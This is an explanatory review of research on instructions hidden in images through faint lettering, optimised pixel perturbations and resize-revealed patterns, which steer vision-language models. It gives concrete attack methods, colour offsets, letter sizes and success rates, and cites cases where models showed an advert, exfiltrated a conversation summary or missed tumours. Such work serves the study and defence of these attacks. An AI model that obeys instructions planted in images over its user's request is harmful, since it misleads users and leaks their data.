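# Instructions hidden in images by imperceptible colour and shape changes, and how they steer vision-language models

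## What does it mean to hide an instruction in an image?

A hidden instruction in an image is a command that a human viewer overlooks but a vision-language model follows. A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on VLMs. People ask these models questions about photographs, scans, charts and screenshots, many of which come from strangers. Anyone who has altered the picture may be able to change the answer without changing the question. The alteration can be lettering in almost the same colour as its background, small changes to pixel values that spell nothing, or a pattern that turns into lettering only when software resizes the picture. Demonstrations date back to at least 2023. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) describes an apparently blank square whose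 off-white text made OpenAI's GPT-4V produce an advertisement.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and images of stained tissue from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They added a short text telling the model to report a healthy organ. In some versions the text was tiny, or had so little contrast with its surroundings that an observer would not readily see it. They asked four commercial models from 2024 to describe the pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed the tumour in 22% of trials without the added text and in 89% of trials with it. The 89% figure pools every form of the attack, including plainly legible text and text in the written prompt.

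Hiding the text weakened the attack on some models but not others. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text did about as much harm as large, high-contrast text. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of tumours with high-contrast text but only 14% with low-contrast text. It missed 35% with no injection, so the faint text probably had no effect on it.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested the idea on surgical video with newer models. On ten clips with visible bleeding, a conspicuous overlay denying the bleeding cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 77%, while small red text cut it to 87%. Another disguise imitated the device information that surgical screens normally display. Anyone could read it, but it relied on viewers not looking closely. Such camouflage is related to hidden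 instructions in the narrower sense, but those use changes in colour or shape that are too slight for a viewer to notice.

### From pixels to the model's input

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel usually holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Black is (0, 0, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255). Two neighbouring values may look identical to a person, but the model's computation starts from the numbers, which are different.

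Before that computation begins, the service often shrinks the picture. Anthropic limits the longer edge to 2,576 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models and to 1,568 pixels for its other models. It also caps the number of visual tokens, the units in which the model takes in an image, at 4,784 for the newer models. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, each token covers a square of 28 × 28 pixels. Under that cap, at most about 3.75 million of the 36 million pixels in a 6,000 × 6,000 picture reach the model, so it receives a different image from the one the user sees.

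Software next cuts the image into small squares called patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 32 rows of 32 patches, so each patch is 32 pixels wide and holds 3,072 colour values. A neural network called the vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent what the patches contain. In many designs, another layer converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words.

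At this point the picture and the user's question meet. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, a study from Cornell Tech and the University of Massachusetts, write the whole process as one formula. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

*y* = D( T(*p*) ⊕ V(*x*) )

Here *p* is the user's text, *x* the image, T the text encoder, V the vision encoder, D the language model, and *y* its answer. The sign ⊕ joins the vectors from T and V end to end in one sequence, and D computes its answer from the entire sequence. Nothing in the formula gives the vectors from T more authority than those from V, although the text comes from the user and the image may come from a stranger.

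Language models are useful because they follow instructions, which also lets a picture carry a command. Willison argued in 2023 that nobody had found a reliable way to make them tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about words on signs and paper bags in front of a camera. They argue that a model may treat any text it sees as a command, without checking where the text came from.

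In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that words in an image often fail to override an explicit request from the user. They suggest that current models may treat such words as data, perhaps because training teaches them to follow instructions mainly through the text channel. Still, their attack, which uses visible text, succeeded in at least 47% of attempts to trigger an unauthorised action on each commercial model they tested. Models therefore seem to learn some tendency to separate data from instructions during training, but their architecture does not enforce it.

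### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and adversarial examples

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model processes, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. In direct injection, the attacker writes them into the prompt. In indirect injection, they arrive through content "that the model retrieves or is given" (*Walking the Embedding Space*, 2026), such as a web page, a document or a picture. Instructions hidden in images are mostly indirect injection. They have an advantage over written ones because, according to the same paper, common defences examine the text input and not the pixels.

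*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* uses a stock chart as its main example. The user shows the chart to LLaVA, an open VLM, and asks how the stock is performing. Depending on how the pixels were altered, the model gives an optimistic reading, a pessimistic reading, or an answer containing spam or a link. Each answer still refers to the chart, so the user has little reason to be suspicious.

The threat model in this example is the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and know. The attacker alters an image and plants it on a website or in a message. The victim finds it and submits it to a VLM. The attacker cannot add text to that conversation and knows nothing about the victim's question except that it will concern the image. Chen and colleagues make similar assumptions. They treat the user's instruction as trusted and the image as untrusted, and they assume the attacker cannot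 reach the system's own instructions, tools or chat history.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker rather than the victim, and wants the model to break its developer's safety rules, sometimes using a specially prepared image. The image and the typed request serve the same goal, and it does not matter if the output looks strange. Injection through an image is harder because the hidden instruction must override a request that the user sincerely made, often while keeping the answer plausible. Chen and colleagues point out that many earlier experiments did not test this conflict, because they gave the model no user question, a generic one, or one that the attacker controlled. For example, in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-4-turbo images with no accompanying text, so their results cannot show whether the model would have followed the hidden text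 over a real question.

Both attacks are related to an older one, the adversarial example, which is an input with small changes that cause a model to make a mistake, classically a wrong label from an image classifier. They differ from it largely in how much of the output the attacker must control. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, and the attacker may need one of them exactly. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the resulting trade-off: adversarial examples are hard to see but give little control over the wording of the output, whereas instructions written legibly into a picture give fine control but are easy to spot. A hidden instruction is an attempt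 to control the wording while remaining hard to see.

### How much change, and how often it works

To say that a change is small, researchers need a measure. The usual one is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the largest change allowed to any colour value of any pixel. If *x* is the original image and δ (delta) the change, the attacker may use any δ that satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The left-hand side, the L∞ norm, is the largest change to any one colour value in the image. Ding and colleagues set ε at 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. An orange pixel with the values (200, 120, 40) can then have a red value from 184 to 216, a green value from 104 to 136 and a blue value from 24 to 56. The colour (216, 104, 40) is within these limits, but (200, 120, 57) is not, because its blue value has changed by 17, even though its red and green values are unchanged.

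The budget limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million colour values, and the attacker may shift every one. A small ε also does not guarantee that people will miss the result, since a shift that is invisible in foliage may be visible in a clear sky. Ding and colleagues nevertheless include the bound in their definition of invisibility. The bound is easy to compute, but only a test with human viewers could confirm that people do not notice the changes.

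The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts. The division is trivial, but each research team decides for itself what counts as a success, and the choices differ a great deal:

- Clusmann and colleagues count, in effect, only the additional errors. GPT-4o missed 89% of tumours under attack and 22% without it, which gives an ASR of 67%.
- Ding and colleagues ask a language model to score how closely the output resembles the attacker's target sentence, and count anything above 0.3 as a success. Under the stricter of their two criteria they report an ASR of 74% on GPT-4o in an image captioning task, with an average similarity of 0.339. Even if every failure scored zero, the successes averaged less than 0.46.
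- Chen and colleagues require a materially harmful result, such as the disclosure of private data or a command to a software tool with the exact function name and arguments.

Chen's team used this last standard to test the method from Ding's team and another method that writes instructions into the image. Neither had an ASR above 18% on any commercial model. The models were also newer, so the criterion alone may not explain the gap. Still, readers can rarely compare ASRs from different papers without checking what each team counted as a success.

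### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For attacks through images, the most important knowledge is of the model's internals. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A program can use these weights to compute gradients, which indicate whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would bring the model closer to the desired answer. The program adjusts the values accordingly and repeats the process many times, producing a perturbation that nobody could have drawn by hand. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech needed between one and three and a half hours per image, using one or two professional graphics processors.

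An attacker with black-box access sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. This is normal for commercial models, whose owners keep the weights secret. The attacker can try different inputs and observe the answers, or compute a perturbation on an open model and hope that it also works on the target model. Ling and colleagues assume an attacker with even less access, who cannot query the deployed system at all and never learns what its user asks.

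### Three kinds of hidden instruction

The three kinds differ in what they demand of the attacker and of the model.

| Kind | What the attacker needs | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Faint lettering: readable text in a colour close to its background | Control over the image; no access to the weights | Read text at very low contrast and treat it as an instruction |
| Optimised perturbation: computed pixel changes with no legible text in them | Gradients from the target model or from a sufficiently similar open one | No reading ability; its vision encoder must turn the changed pixels into vectors that steer the answer |
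| Pattern revealed by resizing: lettering that emerges in the smaller copy | Knowledge, or a good guess, of how the system shrinks images | Read the lettering that emerges and treat it as an instruction, after software has resized the image |

Zhang and colleagues tried faint lettering on three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. It failed on all of them because they could not read even black text on a white background. The same models did respond to optimised perturbations, which work as a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that conditions a language model as written words would. Poor reading therefore gives a model some accidental protection against faint lettering but none against optimised perturbations, and models lose that protection as they get better at reading.

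An attacker can also combine these approaches. Ding and colleagues lay faint text over the image and add an optimised perturbation, keeping the sum of the two within the budget of 16. The text had little influence by itself unless the user asked whether the picture contained any. But removing it from the combination lowered the ASR on GPT-4o from 81% to 66% under the looser of their two criteria.

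## How can a model read text in a colour almost identical to the background?

ChatGPT users discovered the technique of using faint lettering soon after OpenAI let them upload pictures. On 14 October 2023, Willison collected several images that people had posted to show that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, would follow instructions inside them. Two of the images had plainly visible text. Meet Patel's image contained black words on white, and GPT-4V greeted the user instead of describing the picture. Johann Rehberger, red team director at Electronic Arts according to DailyAI, put his instructions in a cartoon robot's speech bubbles, and the model sent a summary of the preceding conversation to a server he controlled.

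Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, uploaded what looked like an empty white square and asked GPT-4V what it said. The model replied that it did not know and added that the cosmetics chain Sephora was having a sale, following instructions written on the square in off-white text. In his 14 October post, which DailyAI reproduces, Goodside described the square as an unobtrusive background for a web page. Daniel Feldman hid an instruction in a picture of a résumé, which The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* presented as an indication of how a real attack might work.

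These posts showed that the trick could work, but not how often, because a screenshot of one success leaves out any failures. Goodside's example was also an easy case because the square contained nothing else for the model to describe and his question asked it to look for text. The faint text in Ding and colleagues' attack, when used on its own, did little without such a question.

### How a faint letter survives encoding

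When someone draws a letter in a slightly lighter colour than its background, all the pixels inside the letter change in the same direction. This makes it much easier to detect than random noise of the same strength. In the usual design of a vision encoder, the first step multiplies each colour value in a patch by a weight learned in training and adds up the products. It does this many times with different sets of weights. If a letter raises the values inside its outline by an amount *d*, each sum changes by

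Δ = *d* × Σ *w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight for colour value *i*, and the sum covers only the values inside the letter. Some sets of weights respond to edges: they have positive weights on one side of a line and negative weights on the other. If the edge of a letter runs along that line, the letter covers mostly weights of one sign, and their contributions add up. Random noise raises some values and lowers others, so most of its contributions cancel out. Making the letter half as strong halves Δ but does not remove it.

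The letter still has to stand out from the texture around it. Suppose the brightness of a background varies randomly from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 10, and a letter raises it by 8. Comparing one pixel inside the letter with one outside reveals little, because two background pixels typically differ by about 10 × √2 ≈ 14. But if the encoder in effect compares the average of 60 pixels inside with the average of 60 outside, the random difference between the averages is only about 10 × √(2/60) ≈ 1.8, less than a quarter of the letter's shift of 8. In real backgrounds such as foliage or brickwork, neighbouring pixels vary together, so averaging removes less of the noise, and the texture has edges of its own. Faint lettering should therefore work best on plain surfaces such as walls and skies.

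To read hidden text, a model must recognise letters as well as detect their edges. Developers train VLMs to read so that the models can transcribe documents and answer questions about signs, forms and screenshots. How well a model reads depends on the examples in its training data (Zhu, 2025, *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*). A model that has learned to read pale print on a bad scan may well be able to read pale print hidden on purpose.

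Nagaraja and colleagues illustrate the colouring with a patch of 4 × 4 pixels. They average the red, green and blue values of the 16 pixels, which gives (37, 36, 39), a very dark grey. They then add 20 to each value and draw the letter A in the resulting colour, (57, 56, 59). Because all three values rise by the same amount, the letter is a lighter grey with no noticeable tint of its own.

On a textured background, a letter with this offset of 20 can exceed a perturbation budget of 20, because the letter has a single colour while the pixels it replaces vary around their average. A pixel that was (50, 50, 50) changes by at most 9 in any of its values, but one that was (25, 25, 25) changes by as much as 34. On a plain background, the same offset would stay within the budget.

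### Sharp edges and low contrast

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that sharp outlines dominate what models read. The researchers made 300 images, each with two texts in the same place, one in thin, sharp contours and the other in soft shading. In their example, the contours spell SORRY ROBOT and the shading spells HAPPY HUMAN. Ten volunteers read both texts correctly in 96% of the images at a resolution of 512 × 512 pixels.

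The researchers gave the same test to six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. When asked to transcribe all the text, the models got the contour text exactly right in 80% to 99% of the images and the shaded text in none. Even when told where to look, no model scored above 1% on the shaded text. But when the researchers shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, the contours disappeared and the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently read soft letters, but not when sharp ones were present. The contours in this experiment were not faint, and the researchers did not vary the contrast, so the results do not show how weak an edge can become before a model fails to detect it.

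*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate mobile phones by looking at screenshots, claims that these agents process raw pixel values without the biological limits of human vision and reliably read text at 3% opacity. At that opacity, the colour on the screen is a mixture of 3% text colour and 97% background, so even black text on a white page lowers the colour values only from 255 to about 247.

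The colour difference does reach the model as numbers, but models also have limits on the contrast they can detect. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured these limits in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, using a method from research on human vision. They showed eight open models, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, grey noise patterns of varying coarseness and contrast, and asked whether there was a pattern in the image. They defined the detection threshold as the contrast at which a model answered yes half the time. The models were mostly less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. None matched the human sensitivity curve in both shape and scale.

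The answers also depended on the wording of the question, which the researchers phrased in 25 ways. Changing a single word could change whether some models reported a pattern. These were small models tested on noise, and larger ones may do better with letters. Still, a model doesn't necessarily detect every difference in the pixel values it receives.

### Letters in the most uniform part of the picture

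Zhu measured how often faint lettering works within a fixed perturbation budget. The method finds the areas of a picture where the colour is most consistent, then shifts every pixel inside the letters by the full budget ε. It needs no gradients and very little computing power. Zhu tested it on 500 photographs from a collection covering 37 breeds of cats and dogs. For each photograph, LLaVA-Next-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, had to choose the right breed from four names. The hidden text was an instruction to give one of the three wrong names, picked at random. Without an attack, the model answered correctly 91% of the time.

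For comparison, Zhu also tried optimised perturbations. Gradients for a 72-billion-parameter model would have taken a great deal of computation, so Zhu computed the perturbations with a related 7-billion-parameter model, or with the vision encoder the two models share, and tested whether they transferred to the larger model. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen breed in the best result for each type of attack.

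| Budget ε (of 255) | Lettering, written once | Lettering, written four or eight times | Transferred gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 48.6% | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32 | 69.4% | 76.6% | 12.6% |

The lettering steered the model towards a specific wrong answer. In the best configuration at ε = 32, the model named a wrong breed for 76.8% of the pictures and the attacker's breed for 76.6%, so almost all of its mistakes were the attacker's choice. One of the gradient attacks with the same budget caused mistakes on 46.2% of the pictures but produced the attacker's breed on only 9.4%. Without an attack, the model gets 9% of the breeds wrong. If those errors are spread evenly across the three wrong names, the model gives the attacker's breed by chance in about 3% of cases.

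The table also gives the gradient results from the version of the test that favours those attacks. In it, Zhu applied the perturbation after the picture had been preprocessed, which someone who only supplies an image cannot do. When Zhu altered only the original picture, the gradient attacks never produced the attacker's breed in more than 5.4% of cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lettering works better than transferred perturbations. It does not show how lettering compares with perturbations computed on the target model itself, which can be far more effective.

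The effect of letter size also depended on the budget. At ε = 8, with the text written eight times, the success rate was 7.4% for the smallest of the five sizes, 37.6% for the middle one and 23.6% for the largest. Zhu attributes this to small letters being hard to read and large ones extending beyond the uniform part of the picture. At ε = 32, the four larger sizes all scored between 74.6% and 76.4%, presumably because the stronger contrast made up for the uneven background, but the smallest still reached only 25%. With 500 pictures, the standard error of each percentage is about two points, so the small differences could be due to chance.

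Zhu's test was more realistic than one without a user question, because the model had a real task to do. But the hidden instruction was to give an answer already among the options, which departs much less from the task than showing an advertisement or emailing a stranger would.

### Three ways to colour the letters

Nagaraja and colleagues sent photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, five times for each setting. They sent no user question with the images, so the hidden text did not have to compete with one. They counted an attempt as successful if the model produced the output the attacker wanted instead of describing the picture.

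They first tried conspicuous neon purple text, and their twelve wordings succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts. They then used a segmentation program, which divides a picture into regions such as pavement, water and people, to find large areas with little texture. They compared three ways of matching the letters to the background in those areas.

| What determines the colour | Highest ASR |
|---|---|
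| The average colour behind each character, plus an offset | 19% with the text in one region, 25% with the text spread over several |
| The colour of each original pixel, plus an offset | 10% |
| The average colour of the whole region, plus an offset | 64% |

The pixel-by-pixel method hides text best, but it removes much of what makes a letter legible. It makes each pixel in the letter slightly brighter than the background pixel it replaces, so the letter keeps the background's texture. When the whole text has a single colour, each letter is a flat shape on a slightly uneven surface, and the model can use both the difference in brightness and the missing texture. Colouring each character separately also gives flat letters, but their colour changes along the line.

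This would explain why the attack still worked in 18% of attempts when the text used the region-wide colour with no offset. Photographs are not uniform, so a letter in the average colour still leaves a faint trace. On a perfectly uniform background, the text would be identical to its surroundings and no model could read it. The success rate rose to 52% with an offset of 15 and 64% with an offset of 20.

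More contrast also helped the character-by-character method, though less. With the text in one region, lightening the letters raised success from 0% at an offset of 5 to 15% at 10 and 19% at 20. Darkening them by the same amounts gave 5%, 9% and 11%. Nagaraja and colleagues do not explain why lighter letters worked better at the larger offsets. The backgrounds in their sample may be part of the reason.

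Letter size strongly affects success even without camouflage. In a separate test, the researchers took eight wordings that had succeeded in at least 90% of attempts at normal size, kept the neon purple, and shrank the text, making 800 attempts at each size. On their scale, where 1.0 is the normal starting size, 38% of attempts succeeded at 0.3, 27% at 0.25, 10% at 0.2 and none at 0.1. The researchers call 0.3 the threshold below which the attack becomes unreliable, but it already failed in 62% of attempts at that size. Because the text was bright purple, the test did not measure how small faint lettering can be and still work.

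### Reading and obeying

A hidden instruction can fail because the model does not read it or because the model reads it and does not follow it. The success rate is the product of two probabilities:

ASR = P(read) × P(obey, given that the model has read)

Most experiments report only how often the attack succeeds. When an attack fails, you can't tell from that number alone whether the text was too faint for the model to read or the model read it and ignored it.

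Zhu tested whether models could read text separately from whether they would follow it, in a preliminary test with a photograph of a tiger and clearly legible text. The easier instruction told the model to say hello and not describe the picture, and the harder one told it to answer as though the animal were a cat. All the models could report the text when asked what was written in the image. But the smaller models followed neither instruction. These were PaliGemma (3 billion parameters), Qwen-VL (7 billion), MiniGPT-v2 (13 billion) and LLaVA models with up to 32 billion. LLaVA-Next-72B and Qwen-VL-Max followed the easier instruction but not the harder one, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed both.

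Zhu concludes that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. That is plausible, but the test used a single photograph, and the models differ in training as well as size. A later model the same size as PaliGemma might behave differently.

The older models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, including a version of LLaVA, could not read even black text on white and so failed at the first step. This seems to contradict Zhu, whose LLaVA models could all read. The results probably differ because the two studies used different models with similar names. Zhang and colleagues used an early LLaVA built on Llama 2, whereas Zhu used several generations of LLaVA, including at least one that its developers had specifically improved at reading. Similarly, Zhu's MiniGPT-v2 is a successor to the MiniGPT-4 that Zhang and colleagues used, despite the lower number in its name.

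*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024) compared how well models read instructions in an image with how often those instructions diverted them from the user's task. GPT-4V and Gemini recognised the instructions with high accuracy. LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 read them less accurately, and the study suggests that this is partly why the attack failed on them. It also found signs that factors other than reading ability influence whether a model follows an instruction in an image.

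The results from Nagaraja and colleagues also suggest that a model can read hidden text and disregard it. With the same colouring method and the same offset of 20, one wording succeeded in 35% of attempts, another in 41%, and the two combined in 64%. If GPT-4-turbo could read all three equally well, it must have read the text in at least 64% of attempts, and so must have read the first wording and disregarded it in at least 29%. The three may not have been equally legible, because a longer text gives the model more chances to read part of the message, but legibility alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

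Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, similarly distinguish readability from safety alignment, by which they mean whether a model refuses to comply with what it has read. They made text in images harder to read and then optimised the images to counteract the damage, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL. The optimisation made the text readable again but also made the models refuse less often. Which effect mattered more depended on the strength of the model's safety filter and on how badly they had degraded the image.

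### Results on newer models

GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023 and has had many successors. Nagaraja and colleagues expect their attack to work on other models that read text in images, because it does not depend on the details of any one model, but they tested no others. The best available check on newer models comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment on scanned documents, they reduced the contrast of their injected text in steps by changing the background behind it from black to almost the colour of the page.

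At full contrast, the attack made Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 issue an unauthorised command to a software tool in 47% of cases. At the lowest contrast, it never worked on either. Claude's rate reached zero well before that, at a contrast where the attack still worked on GPT-5.5 13% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 85% at full contrast to 77% at the lowest. This test is much harder than the one given to GPT-4-turbo, because the user had asked an unrelated question about the document and the command had to be correct in every detail. So at least one commercial model of 2026 can read very faint text and act on it against the user's wishes.

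It is less clear why the other two models resisted. They may have been unable to read the faint text, or have read it but given it less weight than bold text at the top of the page. Chen and colleagues counted only the final command, which leaves both explanations open. Deciding between them would require asking the same models to transcribe the faint text, as Zhu did with the tiger.

Models also don't consistently become more or less sensitive to contrast from one generation to the next. In the oncology study by Clusmann and colleagues, low-contrast text harmed GPT-4o about as much as high-contrast text, while the later GPT-5.5 withstood the faintest text Chen and colleagues tried. The tasks were very different, so this does not prove that OpenAI's models have improved, but a result for one model is a poor guide to another, even one from the same company.

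## What letter sizes and distortions can a model still read?

Readers can also miss text in strong colours if it is tiny, blurred or turned on its side. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), models shown images at a quarter of the original resolution still named the colour of text correctly more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did no better than chance at estimating font size. Shrinking a patch of colour leaves its colour intact, but shrinking a letter can erase the details that identify it, such as the gap that distinguishes a C from an O.

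### Small letters in large images

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested how large text must be for seven models to read it. Each picture showed a code of five random letters and digits on a small white label, with a red ring around it and plain grey everywhere else. They varied the height of the capital letters from 4 to 128 pixels and estimated the height at which each model would get the whole code right half the time. The table gives this readable height in pixels, measured on the original image.

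| Model and setting | Image 1,024 pixels wide | Image 8,000 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, current size limit | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older size limit | 4.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high resolution | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low resolution | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high detail | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 15.1 |

Most of the increase comes from the services shrinking the larger image. Take a capital letter 18 pixels tall in a photograph of 8,000 × 6,000 pixels. Claude's current limits reduce the photograph to 2,212 × 1,659 pixels, so the letter's height becomes

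18 × 2,212 / 8,000 ≈ 5.0 pixels

Under the older limits, the photograph is 1,270 pixels wide and the letter is 2.9 pixels tall. According to the table, Sonnet would usually read a code at the letter size in the first case and usually fail at 2.9 pixels. A person who opens the original file and zooms in sees the letter at its full height of 18 pixels.

Shrinking a letter also makes it fainter, because its strokes get thinner. A stroke that was 2 pixels wide is now 0.55 pixels wide, so it fills only about half of each pixel it crosses. With simple averaging, a black stroke on white becomes mid-grey, with a value of about 114 instead of 0, and a faint stroke that differed from its background by 20 now differs by 11 at most.

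Shrinking is not the whole explanation. Qwen's readable height rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across three image sizes that its service leaves untouched.

Readable letters can be much smaller than the patches into which software cuts an image. In *See the Text* (2025), a system that feeds text to a language model as pictures, the type is 7 pixels high and a patch of 14 × 14 pixels holds about 1.1 text tokens on average, or roughly a word. The vision encoder must represent all of that in the patch's vector. Giving it more patches per letter helps even when the picture contains no more detail. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) enlarged an image of text whose characters were about 6 pixels tall. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 49% of the relevant passages when the characters were 9 pixels tall and 86% when they were 15.

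The model was worse at using the text than at reading it. At 15 pixels it answered 64% of the questions correctly from the image, and it needed 24 pixels to reach 81%. Models that reason before answering had little or no such gap, because they usually repeated the text in their reasoning. Shi tested questions, not instructions, but the result suggests that a model may be able to transcribe a small hidden instruction and still not act on it.

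AI agents can also enlarge part of an image themselves. When Vohra and Xu cut large photographs into up to nine tiles, Claude and Gemini's accuracy on questions about small objects rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. An instruction that is too small to read in the full picture may become readable this way. But no model got a single code right when the letters in the image it received were less than half the readable height.

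### Blur, typeface and viewing angle

Models read clean digital text more easily than text filmed on real objects. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) found that most commercial models got at least 90% of characters right on generated eye charts down to a height of about 5 pixels, while GPT-4o needed 7.2 pixels. They also had volunteers film packaging, books and other household objects while walking backwards, which made the text smaller and blurrier. On these videos, accuracy began to fall when the letters were still about 20 pixels tall.

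Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which lowers the contrast of thin strokes and fills the gaps between them. The damage therefore depends on how wide the blur is compared with the strokes. A model can use context to guess some of the words it cannot make out. Tang and Shin point out, for example, that "Nutrition Facts" on a label is almost always followed by "Calories". The random codes in the eye exam provided no such context, but an instruction in ordinary English might.

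Typeface also affects accuracy. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), changing the style of the text altered accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most.

Rotating a letter by 90° removes none of its strokes, so any loss of accuracy probably comes from training on mostly upright text. Perspective does remove detail, because letters on a sign turned 60° away from the camera keep their height but appear half as wide, with vertical strokes half as thick. There is less evidence on perspective than on rotation or blur, though the InkJect attack uses skewed text to evade OCR scanners.

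### Testing size and distortion in an attack

Nagaraja and colleagues saw their attack weaken as they shrank the text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers many more conditions. In it, researchers at the technology company Cisco gave four models 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse them. Each model received every prompt as plain text and as black letters on a white image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, in twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. At 20 pixels, the researchers also compared ten visual conditions, including rotation, blur, noise, inverted colours and a combination of blur, noise and low contrast.

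GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as a success if it contained any information that could help with the harmful request, even if it came with warnings. These were jailbreaks, so the text in the image didn't have to override an innocent user's question.

At a font size of 6 pixels, the ASR ranged from 0.3% to 24%, depending on the model. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues, in a Cisco blog post on the study, report that it rose rapidly up to 10 pixels and then levelled off. Capitals in a typical sans-serif font are about 70% as tall as the font size, so at 6 pixels they are about 4 pixels tall, close to the limits measured by Vohra and Xu and by Tang and Shin. GPT-4o may have received smaller letters. *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation for an earlier model under which an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels shrinks to 768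 × 768. If the same rule applied to GPT-4o, the capitals were about 3 pixels tall.

Plain text worked much better than images on two of the models. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the prompts as text but only 7.7% as images at 20 pixels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 46.6% and 16.4%. Making the letters larger no longer helped much, so poor legibility is unlikely to explain the gap. It is more likely that these models refuse requests in images more readily, or treat the words as something to describe. On Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, images worked nearly as well as text once the letters were large enough to read.

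Distortion also affected the models differently. Moderate blur left Mistral's rate almost unchanged at 73.5% but lowered Qwen's by 10 points. Heavy blur reduced Claude's rate to 0.7%. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, rotating the text by 30° roughly halved the rate for Claude, Mistral and Qwen, while GPT-4o's fell only from 7.7% to 6.1%. However, the paper's discussion groups Claude with GPT-4o as relatively stable under rotation, which is hard to reconcile with the halving of Claude's rate.

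### Embedding distance as a predictor

The Cisco researchers wanted a way to predict these results without querying the models under attack. They used embedding models, which turn both text and images into vectors and are trained to give an image and its matching text similar vectors. Let *t* be the vector for the prompt as text and *v* the vector for the image of that prompt, both scaled to length 1. The embedding distance is

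*d* = ‖*t* − *v*‖₂ = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. A small distance means that the encoder represents the picture of the words much as it represents the words themselves.

Small type and heavy distortion increased the distance, and the ASR fell as the distance grew. The researchers measured this relationship with the correlation coefficient *r*, which is −1 for a perfectly linear decrease and 0 for no linear relationship. Across font sizes, *r* was between −0.71 and −0.80 with the embedding model JinaCLIP and between −0.81 and −0.93 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Across distortions, it ranged from −0.63 to −0.99. The weakest of these correlations, for GPT-4o, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

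These correlations are strong, but the two analyses have only twelve and ten points. Each point is an average for one font size or one visual condition, so the coefficients do not show whether distance can predict which of two prompts will succeed at the same font size.

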